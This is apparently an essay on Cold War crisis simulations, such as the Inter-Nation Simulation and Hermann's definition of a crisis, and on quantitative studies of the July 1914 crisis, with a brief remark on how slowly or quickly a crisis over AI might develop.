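# Time pressure, surprise and decision quality in Cold War crisis simulations, and what they suggest about AI crises

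## Crisis simulations and the definition of a crisis

A crisis simulation is an exercise in which people or computer programs act for states in an invented or disguised crisis. American researchers built many of the early ones between the mid-1950s and the end of the 1960s, when a handful of officials in Washington and Moscow could start a nuclear war and might have very little time to decide whether to. The researchers wanted to know how threat, time pressure and surprise affect decision quality, meaning how well people choose. They asked whether people under these conditions consider fewer alternatives, ask for less information, or attack when waiting would have served them better. Real crises were hard to study because governments kept the records secret for years and no two cases were similar enough for a clean comparison. In a simulation, an investigator could run the same crisis several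 times, change one thing and watch what the players did.

Artificial intelligence raises the same questions. A confrontation between states over AI systems might leave leaders only minutes to decide, as a missile warning does, or it might build for years without ever reaching a point at which a government would treat it as a crisis. Whether the slow case counts as a crisis depends on how the term is defined, and some of the people who ran the Cold War simulations tried hard to define it precisely.

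### Three formats

Researchers in the 1960s could choose between three formats, which differed mainly in who or what worked out the consequences of a move.

In a free-form game, teams of players act for governments and choose their own moves, and a control team judges the results. The format took shape at the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games, two divisions there built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. The mathematical version failed because its makers could not turn human behaviour into accurate entries for the matrices of game theory. The Social Science Division's version caught on, and universities and the State Department adopted its model. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued RAND's games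 for teaching, for testing strategies ahead of real events, and for finding research problems. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran such games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said at the US Army War College that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing games when they had serious business to attend to (Bloomfield 1959, *Political Gaming*).

MIT later surveyed the 148 officials, officers, academics and others who had served as senior players in nine games since 1958, and 82 took part. Barringer and Whaley (1965) reported the results in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*. Almost two thirds of respondents called their involvement intense or extreme. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the games 4.2 for uncovering policy alternatives that nobody had anticipated and 3.8 for testing hypotheses about decisions in a crisis. The gap is narrow,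 and the respondents were willing players answering the institution that had invited them. Barringer and Whaley themselves made a stronger argument against using free-form games as experiments, which is that nobody can reproduce one. A control team that improvises the world's response will improvise differently next time, so an investigator cannot tell whether a shorter deadline or the referees changed the outcome.

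All-computer models were at the other extreme. Oliver Benson wrote one of the first, the "Simple Diplomatic Game", at the University of Oklahoma in 1959. In *A Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, Krend (1970) rebuilt it from the published accounts. The user chooses an acting state, a target state, and an intensity from 1 (a diplomatic protest) to 9 (all-out war). For every state in the model, the program multiplies the state's share of world power, its interest in the target, and the intensity of the action. The result gives the acting state's first gain and the other states' first losses. The program then computes counteractions on the assumption that states act to win back lost power. It rules out war against an ally, and nuclear war by a state without nuclear weapons. Krend could run the model repeatedly with identical results, which no free-form game allowed.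 But it was useless for studying time pressure because it had no human players.

The man-machine simulation combined the two, with people making the decisions and fixed formulas or a computer working out the consequences. Most of the experiments on threat, time and surprise used one such simulation, the Inter-Nation Simulation (INS), which the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and his group developed at Northwestern University.

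### One period of the Inter-Nation Simulation

In a run of the INS (one complete game with one set of players), several imaginary nations interact over a series of periods. A few players staff each nation. A central decision-maker acts as head of government, and an external decision-maker handles foreign affairs. Some versions added other posts. Coplin (1966), in *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations*, noted that the builders had tried an "aspiring decision-maker", a player waiting for office, but had not made the role part of the basic structure.

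The main decision in each period is how to budget a nation's resources. Each nation has basic capability, a single number that stands for all its productive resources, and force capability, which is its armed strength. The players divide the basic capability among consumption for the population, investment in future capability, and arms. Each nation has its own rate of return for each use, and these differences give nations a reason to trade. *National and International Systems* (Bremer, 1970), which sets out the formulas in detail, gives the example of a nation with a consumption rate of 1.4, which gets 140 units of consumption for every 100 units of capability it spends.

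While they settle the budget, the players deal with the other nations. They send written messages by messenger, form alliances, trade, give and ask for aid, and use an international organisation. They can also give statements to a newspaper, whose editor prints what seems newsworthy. Coplin saw players spend much of their effort on who belonged to which bloc and threaten to seek aid from the other side.

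Then the formulas return the results. They stand in for the "validators", the groups at home whose support the leaders need, and the validators want two things. The first is consumption. If Cmax is what the nation would produce by spending everything on consumption, the least that the population will endure is

Cmin = (1 − Cmax/380,000) × Cmax

and satisfaction with an actual level of consumption C is

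1 + 55 × (C/Cmin − 1) − 41 × (Cmax/Cmin) × (C/Cmin − 1)².

Because of the squared term, each further gain in consumption raises satisfaction by less. The second demand is security. The INS measures an alliance's strength as its forces available for use abroad plus half of its basic capability. To score a nation's security, it divides the strength of the nation's alliance by the combined strength of everyone outside it, multiplies by 3 and adds 1.3. Overall satisfaction, S, is the average of the two scores, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

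Whether the leaders keep their posts depends on S and on "decision latitude", L, which measures how far they can ignore the validators. It is low in an open political system and high in a closed one. The chance of holding office is

0.01 × (11 − L) × S + 0.1 × (L − 1).

Consider a nation that has 38,000 units of basic capability, gets one unit back for each it spends, and has a minimum consumption of 34,200. If the players put 95 per cent of the budget into consumption, the first score is about 3.9. If the rival alliances are equally strong, the second score is 4.3 and S is about 4.1. The leaders then have a 41 per cent chance of staying in office with the lowest latitude, and a 94 per cent chance with a latitude of 10. They have only 1,900 units left for everything else. In Bremer's version, basic capability wears out by 2, 5 or 10 per cent each period, at random. In the middle case, replacing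 what has worn out takes all 1,900 units and leaves nothing for the armed forces, which lose between 20 and 40 per cent of their strength in the same period. A leader who wants to arm must cut the voters' consumption or find an ally.

Falling support can also lead to a revolution. If satisfaction drops below a set level, a random draw decides whether one occurs, with a probability that depends on the type of political system and the share of the armed forces that the leaders have held back for internal control. In a revolution, the nation loses all of those internal forces and a fifth of its basic capability, though the government gains a little extra goodwill for the next two periods.

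Unlike a plain classroom exercise, the INS gave players something to lose, but it gave them little sense of history. In a run at Northwestern in November 1964, Coplin saw a nation that stood for an Eastern European state leave the equivalent of the Soviet bloc for the American one because it stood to gain more there. The players had none of the vested interests and habits of thought that would have held a real government back. The simulation's formulas fit slow processes best. When Bremer replaced the players with programmed rules and compared this all-computer model with real international systems, the match improved if one period stood for a decade instead of a year. He also tested how national characteristics relate to behaviour such as trade and arms spending. The original INS agreed with the real world on just under half of the relationships, and the all-computer version on about two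 thirds. None of these tests concerned hurried decisions, but they suggest that anything we can learn about haste from the INS comes from its human players and the messages and deadlines an experimenter gives them, and hardly at all from its economics.

Speaking of "the" INS also requires care because its versions may count as different simulations, and a result from one is evidence primarily about that one. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, divided a simulation into the reality it represents, the representation, and the rules by which the representation runs, and argued that changing any one of these creates a new simulation. Experimenters changed them constantly. Bremer identified separate lines of development for teaching, for laboratory experiments and for testing the model as a theory.

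### Why the Navy paid

Project Michelson, a research programme directed by Thomas Milburn at the US Naval Ordnance Test Station in China Lake, California, funded much of this work. It paid for an early attempt to run the INS as the crisis of July 1914, the subject of *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967). Hermann and Hermann first wrote up the attempt for the Navy in a series called "Studies in Deterrence". The project also sponsored the last of the MIT series that Barringer and Whaley surveyed, which combined games with experiments on deterrence. Hermann's *Publications* lists a final report to the project, dated April 1965, on crisis in foreign policy making.

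A weapons test station was an unlikely sponsor of experiments with imaginary states. It probably sponsored them because the Navy was acquiring Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from under water. The Department of Defense gave the programme emergency priority for funds in January 1958, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy*. Such a missile succeeds if nobody ever fires it, and that depends on what another country's leaders conclude when they feel threatened and rushed. Engineers at a test site could measure the missile's range and accuracy, but not whether a threat would restrain a frightened government or provoke it. Experiments with players offered at least some evidence about that.

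### Hermann's definition

Charles Hermann, a political scientist at Princeton who had worked with Guetzkow, thought that the study of crises had produced many case histories but very little knowledge that applied from one crisis to another. There were many cases to study. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told a Senate subcommittee that the world had gone through forty-seven international political crises between 1961 and mid-1966. But many writers never defined the word, and others treated every crisis as unique. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, an essay from the end of the 1960s, Hermann proposed to treat a crisis as a stimulus and the decision as a response, which required him to define which situations counted as crises.

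Hermann defines a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people who decide, restricts the time they have to respond "before the decision is transformed", and surprises them when it occurs. A situation must have all three traits to count as a crisis. Earlier writers had named each trait, but seldom all of them at once. Hermann combined them because he suspected that all three together change how people decide in a way that one or two alone do not.

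Decision time in Hermann's definition runs until the situation changes so that the leaders no longer face the same choice. In Korea in 1950 the limit was the collapse of the South Korean army, which would soon have left the United States with nothing to defend if it waited. In Cuba in 1962 it was the moment when Soviet missiles became ready to fire, after which any attempt to remove them risked a launch. President Truman first met his advisers on Korea on Sunday 25 June and committed ground forces early on Friday 30 June. President Kennedy first met his advisers on Cuba on 16 October and proclaimed the blockade a week later. Hermann put both cases close to the short end of the scale, but pointed out that detecting a missile attack would leave far less time. A "short" decision time can therefore mean a week. Hermann also held that people act on their own reading of a situation, so how short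 the time feels matters too. The officials in the Korean case seem to have felt shorter of time than those in the Cuban case, by more than the actual difference in days.

If a crisis depends on what leaders perceive, an investigator has to find out what they perceived. Hermann would have preferred to interview them, with their public statements, their memoirs and the reports of people around them as alternatives. He thought the traits of a crisis could also be assessed objectively, by how far an event obstructs a government's aims, how long it lasts before it changes into something else, how often similar events have happened before, and whether anybody had drawn up a contingency plan. The last two indicate how surprising the situation was.

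### The situational cube

Hermann described situations on three scales: threat from low to high, time from short to extended, and events from surprising to anticipated. He drew the scales as the edges of a cube. The eight corners are pure types, and real situations lie somewhere inside, closer to one corner than to the others. He placed his examples as American decision-makers saw them, except for Suez, which he placed as the British and French governments saw it.

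| Type of situation | Threat | Time | Awareness | Examples | Handling that Hermann expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | Surprise | Korea 1950; Cuba 1962 | The highest officials decide, bypassing routine |
| Innovative | High | Extended | Surprise | Greece and Turkey 1947; Suez 1956 | Wide search, room for new ideas |
| Inertia | Low | Extended | Surprise | Khrushchev's fall 1964 | Talk without a decision |
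| Circumstantial | Low | Short | Surprise | Hungary 1956; hostages at Stanleyville 1964 | Depends on what else is going on |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Anticipated | Berlin blockade 1948; Quemoy 1958 | A prepared plan, little altered |
| Deliberative | High | Extended | Anticipated | Berlin ultimatum 1961 | Many agencies, hard bargaining |
| Routinized | Low | Extended | Anticipated | China's seat at the United Nations | Lower officials follow precedent |
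| Administrative | Low | Short | Anticipated | Loss of the U-2 spy plane 1960 | Middle-level officials act if confident |

Hermann expected that leaders in a crisis, with little time to collect intelligence, would rely on an analogy with an earlier event that only partly fit, or on an old opinion about whether the other side was friendly. They would suppress personal quarrels because they felt they had to agree in the end, and they would tend to overreact or underreact. Afterwards they would stay anxious and put a good deal of energy into seeking allies' support for what they had done.

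The Berlin blockade shows what changes when leaders are not surprised. The stakes were just as high and supplies in the city were running down, but the Soviet Union had been restricting traffic since January 1948, and by early April the American commander, General Clay, had proposed an airlift. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for an airlift to start the next day. Hermann called such decisions reflexive. Because the leaders have done their thinking beforehand, these decisions should come even faster than decisions in a crisis and leave little room for a different plan.

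Officials had more time to respond over Berlin in 1961. On 4 June the Soviet government gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their forces from the city, or it would sign a separate peace with East Germany. It had made a similar demand in 1958, and Khrushchev had been boasting about such a treaty for months. American officials took the threat seriously, and they had time to disagree about it among themselves and with their allies. Hermann classed this as a deliberative situation. He placed Khrushchev's removal from power in October 1964 in the inertia corner, because it surprised Washington but posed no urgent threat and set no deadline. When an event of that kind fits no agency's plans, Hermann expected officials to pass it from office to office without committing to a response.

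Hermann called his statements about the eight corners "hypotheses which may or may not be confirmed by further research", and he allowed that personalities, organisations and other circumstances might outweigh the situation. He chose the historical cases to illustrate the types, so they cannot also serve as a test. The analysis also risks being circular, because an analyst who infers from hurried behaviour that the leaders felt hurried has no independent evidence that time pressure caused the behaviour. How a case is classified also depends on when it is assessed. The loss of the U-2 over the Soviet Union on 1 May 1960 seemed a minor matter, with a cover story already prepared, until the Soviets produced the pilot.

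The cube does offer a way to compare situations. A crisis differs from a reflexive situation only in surprise, from an innovative situation only in decision time, and from a circumstantial situation only in threat. A researcher who could create all eight combinations of these traits could measure what each trait contributes and whether the three together have an effect that none has alone. History does not supply such matched cases, but a simulation might, and Hermann used the INS to try it. It is unclear, though, whether a game can truly surprise people who have come to play one.

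### Abrupt change in a system

Hermann gave a second definition for scholars who study the whole pattern of relations between states rather than the decision-makers of one state. In this systemic sense, a crisis is a sudden change in one or more of the basic variables that hold the system together. His example was the balance of nuclear deterrence. If one superpower suddenly lost or gained the ability to deter the other, the system would be in crisis, whether or not it then broke down.

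The systemic definition of a crisis requires rapid change, and Hermann spelled out what this excludes. A slow shift in exchange rates could transform relations between states in the long run without being a crisis, because no single step is large. A conflict that continues at a steady level would not be a crisis either, so the definition would cover the outbreak of a war but not the years of fighting that followed. This gives the definition a clearer boundary than many of its rivals have, but it leaves out changes that may matter more than most crises do. For example, a gradual change in the nuclear balance could leave one side just as exposed as a sudden one, yet a historian could not say when the crisis began.

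An event can be a crisis under one definition but not the other. A situation may surprise and frighten one government without disturbing any wider pattern, and officials may not notice a sudden shift in the wider pattern that affects them. The definitions also suit different questions. Scholars at the time disputed, for example, whether frequent crises make war more likely, as Quincy Wright held, or teach governments to manage the next one better, as Charles McClelland thought. A study of how a single cabinet behaves during one crisis cannot answer that question, because it concerns systems over decades.

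By the mid-1970s, scholars had proposed more definitions of a crisis but were no closer to agreeing on one. McClelland (1975), in *Crisis and Threat in the International Setting*, complained that fifteen years of research had left them further from a workable definition than when they simply listed Berlin, Suez and Cuba and took the meaning for granted. One author held that the real crises of the 1960s had been economic ones, fought out in conference rooms over farm prices and money. Others expected future crises to take the form of worldwide inflation, shortages or famine. McClelland traced the core idea shared by the definitions to medicine, where a crisis is the turning point at which a patient with an acute disease either recovers or dies, while onlookers feel hope, dread and the urge to do something. Most scholarly definitions had kept that picture, which fits a naval blockade but not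 a problem that resembles a chronic illness, with no single turning point.

### Brecher's revision

Michael Brecher, a political scientist at McGill University, revised Hermann's definition. For Brecher, a state is in a crisis when its leaders perceive a threat to basic values, know that they have only a finite time to respond, and see a heightened probability that they will become involved in military hostilities. He dropped surprise, required time to be limited but not necessarily short, and added the heightened probability of fighting.

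The International Crisis Behavior project, which Brecher led with Jonathan Wilkenfeld for some 45 years, used this definition for crises of single states. It defined an international crisis at the level of the system, as a worsening of hostile exchanges between two or more states, with a higher chance of military hostilities, that unsettles relations between those states and challenges the wider order. *A Study of Crisis* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1997) covered 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994. The later edition of the data covers 487 up to 2017, which include 1,078 crises of individual states. The work still has military readers, and *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) was written for a project that supports US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces.

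Brecher drops the condition of surprise, which allows the Berlin blockade and the shelling of Quemoy to count as crises, as almost any historian would call them. Replacing short time with finite time also allows the six-month ultimatum of 1961 to count. A definition of a Cold War crisis that excludes Berlin is hard to defend, and Brecher's is better on this point. The requirement of likely hostilities gives coders something to look for in the record and keeps economic matters such as the price of wheat out of the data.

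Brecher's definition is less suited to the questions that simulation researchers cared about. Hermann wanted to know whether surprise and haste make leaders decide badly, so he needed to separate hurried situations from unhurried ones and unexpected events from expected ones. Brecher's definition groups them together, so a scholar who uses it can study the effect of haste only by measuring decision time and surprise separately for each case. Its military condition also excludes emergencies in which nobody expects to fight. A financial collapse or a dangerous technical failure could threaten a government's highest goals, leave it hours to act and take it by surprise. Hermann would count it as a crisis, but Brecher would do so only if war had also become more likely.

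A slowly growing danger is hard to classify as a crisis under any of these definitions. Hermann's systemic definition excludes it because it involves no abrupt change. His decision-making definition classes it as an innovative or deliberative situation if leaders see a grave threat, and as an inertia or routinized situation if they do not. Brecher's definition can include it if someone in office notices that time will run out and fears that fighting may follow.

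## Replaying the July 1914 crisis

The crisis that led to the First World War developed slowly at first, then escalated within days. A Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia but waited until 23 July to send its demands, and many of Europe's leaders expected the matter to pass. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) collects some of their remarks. Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, doubted that Austria-Hungary would take serious action and expected the crisis to blow over. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany wrote on 28 July that every reason for war was gone. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day, and a week later the great powers were fighting each other.

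Hermann and Hermann give this chronology of the days in between:

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders general mobilisation, then cancels the order |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation again; France alerts its troops along the German border |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary begins general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising, or Germany will mobilise too |
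| 1 August | France and Germany begin general mobilisation; Germany declares war on Russia |

The 12-hour ultimatum was the shortest formal deadline of the crisis, but the time for decisions had probably run out before Germany sent it. The Russian general Dobrorolski later explained that his army's plan settled everything in advance, and once the moment was chosen there was "no going back". On that account, the Tsar's last real choice came on 30 July, before the second order went out. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, seems to have seen it the same way. Once Nicholas had given in, Sazonov told the general who would issue the orders that he could now smash his telephone and should disappear for the rest of the day. In Berlin, the Kaiser tried at the last minute to send the army only against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, replied that nobody could improvise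 an army of a million men, and it could advance only according to plan, strong in the west and weak in the east.

In terms of Charles Hermann's cube, the monarchs and ministers faced something close to a crisis, while their generals faced a reflexive situation, with a plan they would hardly alter. Much of the civilians' time pressure came from the generals' preparation. This makes July 1914 an awkward case for studying how haste affects judgement, because the leaders had few options as well as little time.

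### Two runs in the summer of 1961

Charles and Margaret Hermann ran their INS version of the crisis at Northwestern in the summer of 1961. Students acted for five states representing Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. The Hermanns set the simulation's basic numbers separately for each state and wrote an international history, statements of each government's domestic and foreign policy, and sketches of the leaders' personalities. They also supplied diplomatic messages from the real crisis with identifying details disguised. They drew on a day-by-day documentary chronology that Stanford University researchers had compiled for 28 June to 6 August.

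The disguise also removed geography. The INS has no map, and the rewritten messages never said where any country lay. Hermann and Hermann had the students draw maps to find out what they imagined, and measured how far apart they put friends and enemies, but the results were too ambiguous to use. The missing geography matters for a replay of 1914 because Germany's position between France and Russia was why its generals had a plan that depended on speed.

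The researchers also wanted players who resembled the people they stood for, so they first had to decide who had really made policy. This was unclear for France, because the president, the premier (who was also foreign minister) and the political director of the foreign ministry were all on a mission to Russia in July. The acting foreign minister was the minister of justice, Bienvenu-Martin, who was new to foreign affairs and relied on an official, Philippe Berthelot. The researchers therefore chose Berthelot, though he had no authority to commit his government. For Austria-Hungary they chose the foreign minister, Count Berchtold, and the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, on whom they had more material than on the other leading Austrians. They passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from a serious illness.

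Hermann and Hermann searched a small sample of written material for each leader's personality traits, using categories from published tests such as the California Psychological Inventory, and then matched students to leaders on those traits. No second coder checked the readings, and the researchers called the traits "only tentative approximations". The matching was ingenious, but better coding would not fully solve its problems. If a student chosen for a likeness to Conrad pushes for war, we cannot tell whether the situation or the selection was the cause.

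For the comparison with history, they used two themes from an earlier Stanford study of the 1914 documents by Dina Zinnes, Robert North and Howard Koch. That study began from the common-sense idea that a state will not go to war if it sees its own power as much smaller than the enemy's, but added that a strong enough feeling of threat or injury can make leaders ignore their weakness. The 1914 documents seemed to fit this exception. As leaders wrote more about threats, they wrote less about capability, and German officials went to war though they knew Germany could not win on two fronts.

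Hermann and Hermann coded their students' statements for hostility and capability to see whether the same pattern would appear among people who did not know they were replaying 1914. Their coders agreed well, with reliabilities of .82 for hostility and .83 for capability. They used simple rank-based tests that suit small samples (the sign test, rank-order correlation and the Mann-Whitney test). However, one result that the researchers calculated for the five great powers in 1914 was no longer statistically significant when Zinnes ran a similar test that included Serbia, the country Austria had just attacked. The historical pattern is therefore not a very secure standard for judging a simulation.

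The experiment also depended on players not recognising the disguised crisis. A player who knows that it ends in a world war may try to prevent one, or may simply act out the history. After the runs, participants marked, on a list of historical situations, those that the simulation resembled exactly or somewhat. Some marked the First World War. However, most marked several situations, and the list also included Hitler's ultimatum to Poland, so marking 1914 may have meant only that the simulation felt like the lead-up to a war. The questionnaire did not record when participants had noticed the resemblance. Hermann and Hermann admitted that an open question might have produced fewer mentions of 1914. They also had some evidence that a messenger had suggested the parallel to several players near the end of one run. Six of the nine messengers, who filled in the same questionnaire, reported a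 similarity to the First World War, perhaps because they saw the messages between all the states.

The researchers acknowledged that two runs could prove little, calling the data "sufficient only to illustrate what might be done" in a larger programme. They said the work examined a way of evaluating simulations and did not directly validate the INS. They had doubted whether to publish, but went ahead because copies of the Navy's report had run out, other scholars were already discussing the runs in print, and nobody had carried out a fuller set. With only two runs, whether either ended in war or peace is weak evidence of how likely war was.

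Later evidence on the INS in general is a little more encouraging. *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (1969) compared correlations from one series of runs with those from a second. Only 2 of the 21 pairs differed by .20 or more, so the general pattern of dealings between simulated nations was much the same in both series. But a correlation across many nations and periods averages out differences between individual players, while the end of a crisis can depend on whether one person sends a message.

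### Time and alternatives in the 1914 documents

The Stanford group, led by Robert North, treated the archives themselves as data. It lent the Hermanns its documents and analyses, and the naval test station that had paid for the replay also supported Holsti's study. The group had good reason to pick 1914, because the record is so full. Zinnes (1966), in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data*, explains that the war brought down the governments of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, and their successors published the files to discredit them. Britain and France seemed to have something to hide until they published most of their files too. Serbia's papers remained almost entirely missing.

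Holsti used this material to study how stress affects leaders. He expected that as stress rose, they would give time more weight in their decisions and think more about the immediate future and less about the distant one. He also compared how they saw the choices open to their own state, their allies and their adversaries. To test the first prediction, he divided the documents into twelve periods with about the same amount of text in each, so an early period might cover two weeks and a late one a single day. He counted how often the leaders treated time as a factor, adjusted the counts, and compared the periods up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August.

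The leaders' concern with time grew in the final week, as he had expected. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned Germany that if British interests required intervention, Britain would have to decide very rapidly and act at once. On 1 August Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the Royal Navy, asked the Cabinet to call out the fleet reserves. The Cabinet did not agree, but he gave the order anyway.

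Some of this urgency had little to do with real danger. On 25 July, when the Tsar approved the mobilisation of several military districts and the Black Sea fleet, he added the words "and Baltic" in his own hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. That fleet was no match for the German navy, but its mobilisation put Berlin under time pressure. When the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, asked the Kaiser to leave his ships in Norway, Wilhelm refused because Russian torpedo boats could reach and close the Danish straits within sixteen hours.

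Holsti noted that no state in 1914 had a weapon that could cripple an enemy's forces in one rapid blow, yet during the last week leaders increasingly believed that their potential enemies were able and intended to strike such a blow. He concluded that weapons that can safely be held back are necessary for restraint but do not guarantee it. Leaders must also believe that they will gain more by waiting than by acting, and that the other side believes the same. Probably the most useful lesson about haste in the 1914 documents is that people can feel they have only hours when the technology would allow them weeks. An estimate of decision time based on the weapons alone will therefore sometimes be far too long.

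The leaders tended to describe their own state as having only one course left and their opponents as free to stop the crisis at any time. The Kaiser disclaimed responsibility for any disaster because, he told the Tsar, Nicholas could still avert it. Britain and Germany also waited for each other to act. The Kaiser thought Britain could calm the situation at once by telling Russia and France that it would not help them, while Grey thought mediation could start in any form Germany found possible, if only Germany would "press the button".

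Leaders said that their allies had no choice, just as they said of themselves. A German document held that Austria-Hungary had to press its demands, by force if necessary, or give up its position as a great power. A British one said that France did not want the war but had to join because of its alliance. Leaders who think an ally has no choice have little reason to restrain it. Bethmann-Hollweg did try to restrain Austria-Hungary on 30 July, when he urged Vienna to accept mediation and warned of the responsibility it would otherwise bear. Moltke undid much of the effect with a telegram that told the Austrians to stand firm and mobilise against Russia at once.

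A sceptic could reply that saying "I have no choice" is an old bargaining move. The economist Thomas Schelling had described it a few years earlier: a player who visibly gives up the power to stop leaves the opponent with the last chance to avoid disaster. Holsti answered that the generals' behaviour in both capitals showed that neither monarch was merely bluffing. He added that the most private papers, including the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams, gave much the same results as the whole collection. This second answer rules out the idea that the statements were all made for show, but it is weaker against self-deception, because rulers can make excuses in private notes too.

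The statements were also partly true. Russia had no plan for mobilising against Austria alone, and Germany had no plan it was willing to use for fighting in the east alone. A count of such statements therefore reflects both how much the leaders' thinking had narrowed and how few options their armies had. Counting also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure on what the leaders wrote, because the threat and the number of telegrams both grew in the final week as time ran short.

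### Hostility as a chain of four steps

Another branch of the Stanford work asked how one side's action turned into the other side's reply. Holsti, Brody and North (2021), in *Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of work they had presented to American psychiatrists in May 1964, broke the process into four steps:

S → r → s → R

S is the stimulus, an act by the other side. The small r is how leaders perceive the other side's attitude or conduct towards them. The small s is how they describe their own attitude or conduct in return, and R is what they do. On 29 July, for example, Russia ordered a partial mobilisation in its southern districts, meant only to deter Austria (S). German leaders saw a serious threat to themselves (r) and declared they would respond in kind (s). Three days later Germany ordered general mobilisation (R), which became the next stimulus for Russia.

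To measure the two middle steps, the researchers extracted more than 5,000 perceptions from documents signed by the leading figures of the five great powers. They classed 986 of these as hostility between the two coalitions and rated their intensity from 1 to 9. For the outer steps, they collected 354 military events from histories and newspapers and rated how violent each was. They then averaged both sets of scores within each of the twelve periods, separately for the Dual Alliance (Germany and Austria-Hungary) and the Triple Entente (Britain, France and Russia). They scored five attitudes in all, including friendship and frustration, but only hostility had a clear relation to violence once they held the others constant.

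Holsti and colleagues expected a side with less at stake to respond roughly in proportion to the violence it faced. The Entente, most of which became involved late, fitted this pattern, with a correlation of .678 between the violence it faced and the violence it returned. For the Dual Alliance, the correlation was .463, which is not statistically significant, and its own statements of hostility predicted its actions better (.673). The Alliance also tended to respond with more violence than it had faced, doing so in nine of the twelve periods by the published scores, and the difference between the coalitions was significant. Holsti and colleagues explained part of this by noting that Austria was fighting a local war it had planned deliberately, regardless of what the great powers did, and that a second, unplanned crisis developed on top of it.

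With only twelve periods, chance could easily produce a gap as large as that between .678 and .463. The finding that the Alliance acted more violently than it was provoked is more reliable, though most historians would have believed this of Austria in July 1914 without a correlation.

The best-known claim in Holsti and colleagues' study, about the step from S to r, is that the Alliance over-perceived the Entente's actions, while the Entente under-perceived the Alliance's. The figures appear to support the first half of this claim. In every period from 17 July onwards, the hostility that the Alliance's leaders perceived scored higher than the violence the Entente had just shown. But the two scores come from different scales, one for words and one for military events, so a 5 on one may not equal a 5 on the other.

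The second half has a worse problem, because the Entente's perceived hostility appears as zero in five of the twelve periods. The scale starts at 1, so a zero can only mean that the collection held no statement of perceived hostility for that period. The calculation nevertheless treats it as if the leaders saw no hostility from the Alliance. Those five periods are the five largest cases of under-perception. Without them, the Entente over-perceived in four periods out of seven, and chance could easily produce the remaining difference between the coalitions. Leaders on one side may still have been more alarmed than leaders on the other, but these numbers do not establish it.

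The group's other results do not depend on this comparison. Hostility rose steadily before any of the mobilisations began, which suggests that leaders were at first reacting to threats and diplomatic moves rather than to troop movements. The perceptions also moved with gold flows and securities prices, so the documents reflected something that affected behaviour outside the foreign ministries. In an earlier study of 1914, Zinnes had found that a state tended to express hostility towards states it saw as hostile to it. She had also expected that a state would notice when another expressed hostility towards it and reply in kind, but the correlations were negative. The research design may have caused this, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every hostile telegram added to the spiral of hostility.

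McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, tried to state the process as a formal model of the messages among six countries during the 38 days before the war. Let R now stand for the hostility of the messages a leader has most recently received, P for the hostility the leader perceives, and E for the hostility the leader expresses. The model makes two assumptions:

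- the probability of each level of P depends only on the leader's previous P and on R;
- the probability of each level of E depends only on the leader's previous E and on the current P.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one, not on earlier ones. McClure and colleagues planned to test first whether the previous level matters at all, and whether incoming messages change perceptions and perceptions change replies. If a leader who receives the same messages perceives more hostility after an alarmed day than after a calm one, then alarm partly sustains itself. The model clearly explains how a quarrel could continue after its cause has faded, but it leaves out how long leaders have to respond. A leader with an hour to answer follows the same rule as one with a week, so the model could describe the July crisis well without showing how haste affects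 decisions.

### The same hypotheses in a game and in the archives

Zinnes also compared simulation with history without using disguised telegrams. She tested whether general statements about hostility held in both the INS and the 1914 documents. Her simulation data came from runs that Richard Brody had designed to study the spread of nuclear weapons, with seven nations and no intended likeness to 1914. If the same statements held for invented states with nuclear arms and for the real states of 1914, it could hardly be because the simulation's scenario was modelled on the 1914 crisis.

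Many of Zinnes's hypotheses concerned blocs. One was that states see more threat from members of the opposing bloc than from their own allies. Another linked the hostility a state perceives to the hostility it expresses. Zinnes counted the simulation and the 1914 data as agreeing on a hypothesis when both gave a statistically significant result. When the simulation supported a hypothesis about expressed hostility, the 1914 data almost always supported it too.

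This agreement depends on measuring hostility differently in the simulation and in 1914. For the simulation, Zinnes used an index that the psychologist Timothy Leary had developed to describe personalities. For 1914, she had only counts of hostile statements. She then tried counts in the simulation too, expecting similar results, but they had small negative correlations with the index, and most of the support for the hypotheses disappeared. She reported this discrepancy but could not explain it.

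The social psychologist Dean Pruitt raised a further objection in a letter to Zinnes. If states both perceive and express more hostility between blocs than within them, perceived and expressed hostility will automatically correlate across pairs of states. Several of her hypotheses therefore followed from others, so confirming them did not provide separate evidence. Zinnes replied that the implication runs only one way, so each hypothesis was still worth testing, and she added tests that removed the overlap. She also warned that 1914 is a single case and perhaps an unusual one, since the crisis ended in war.

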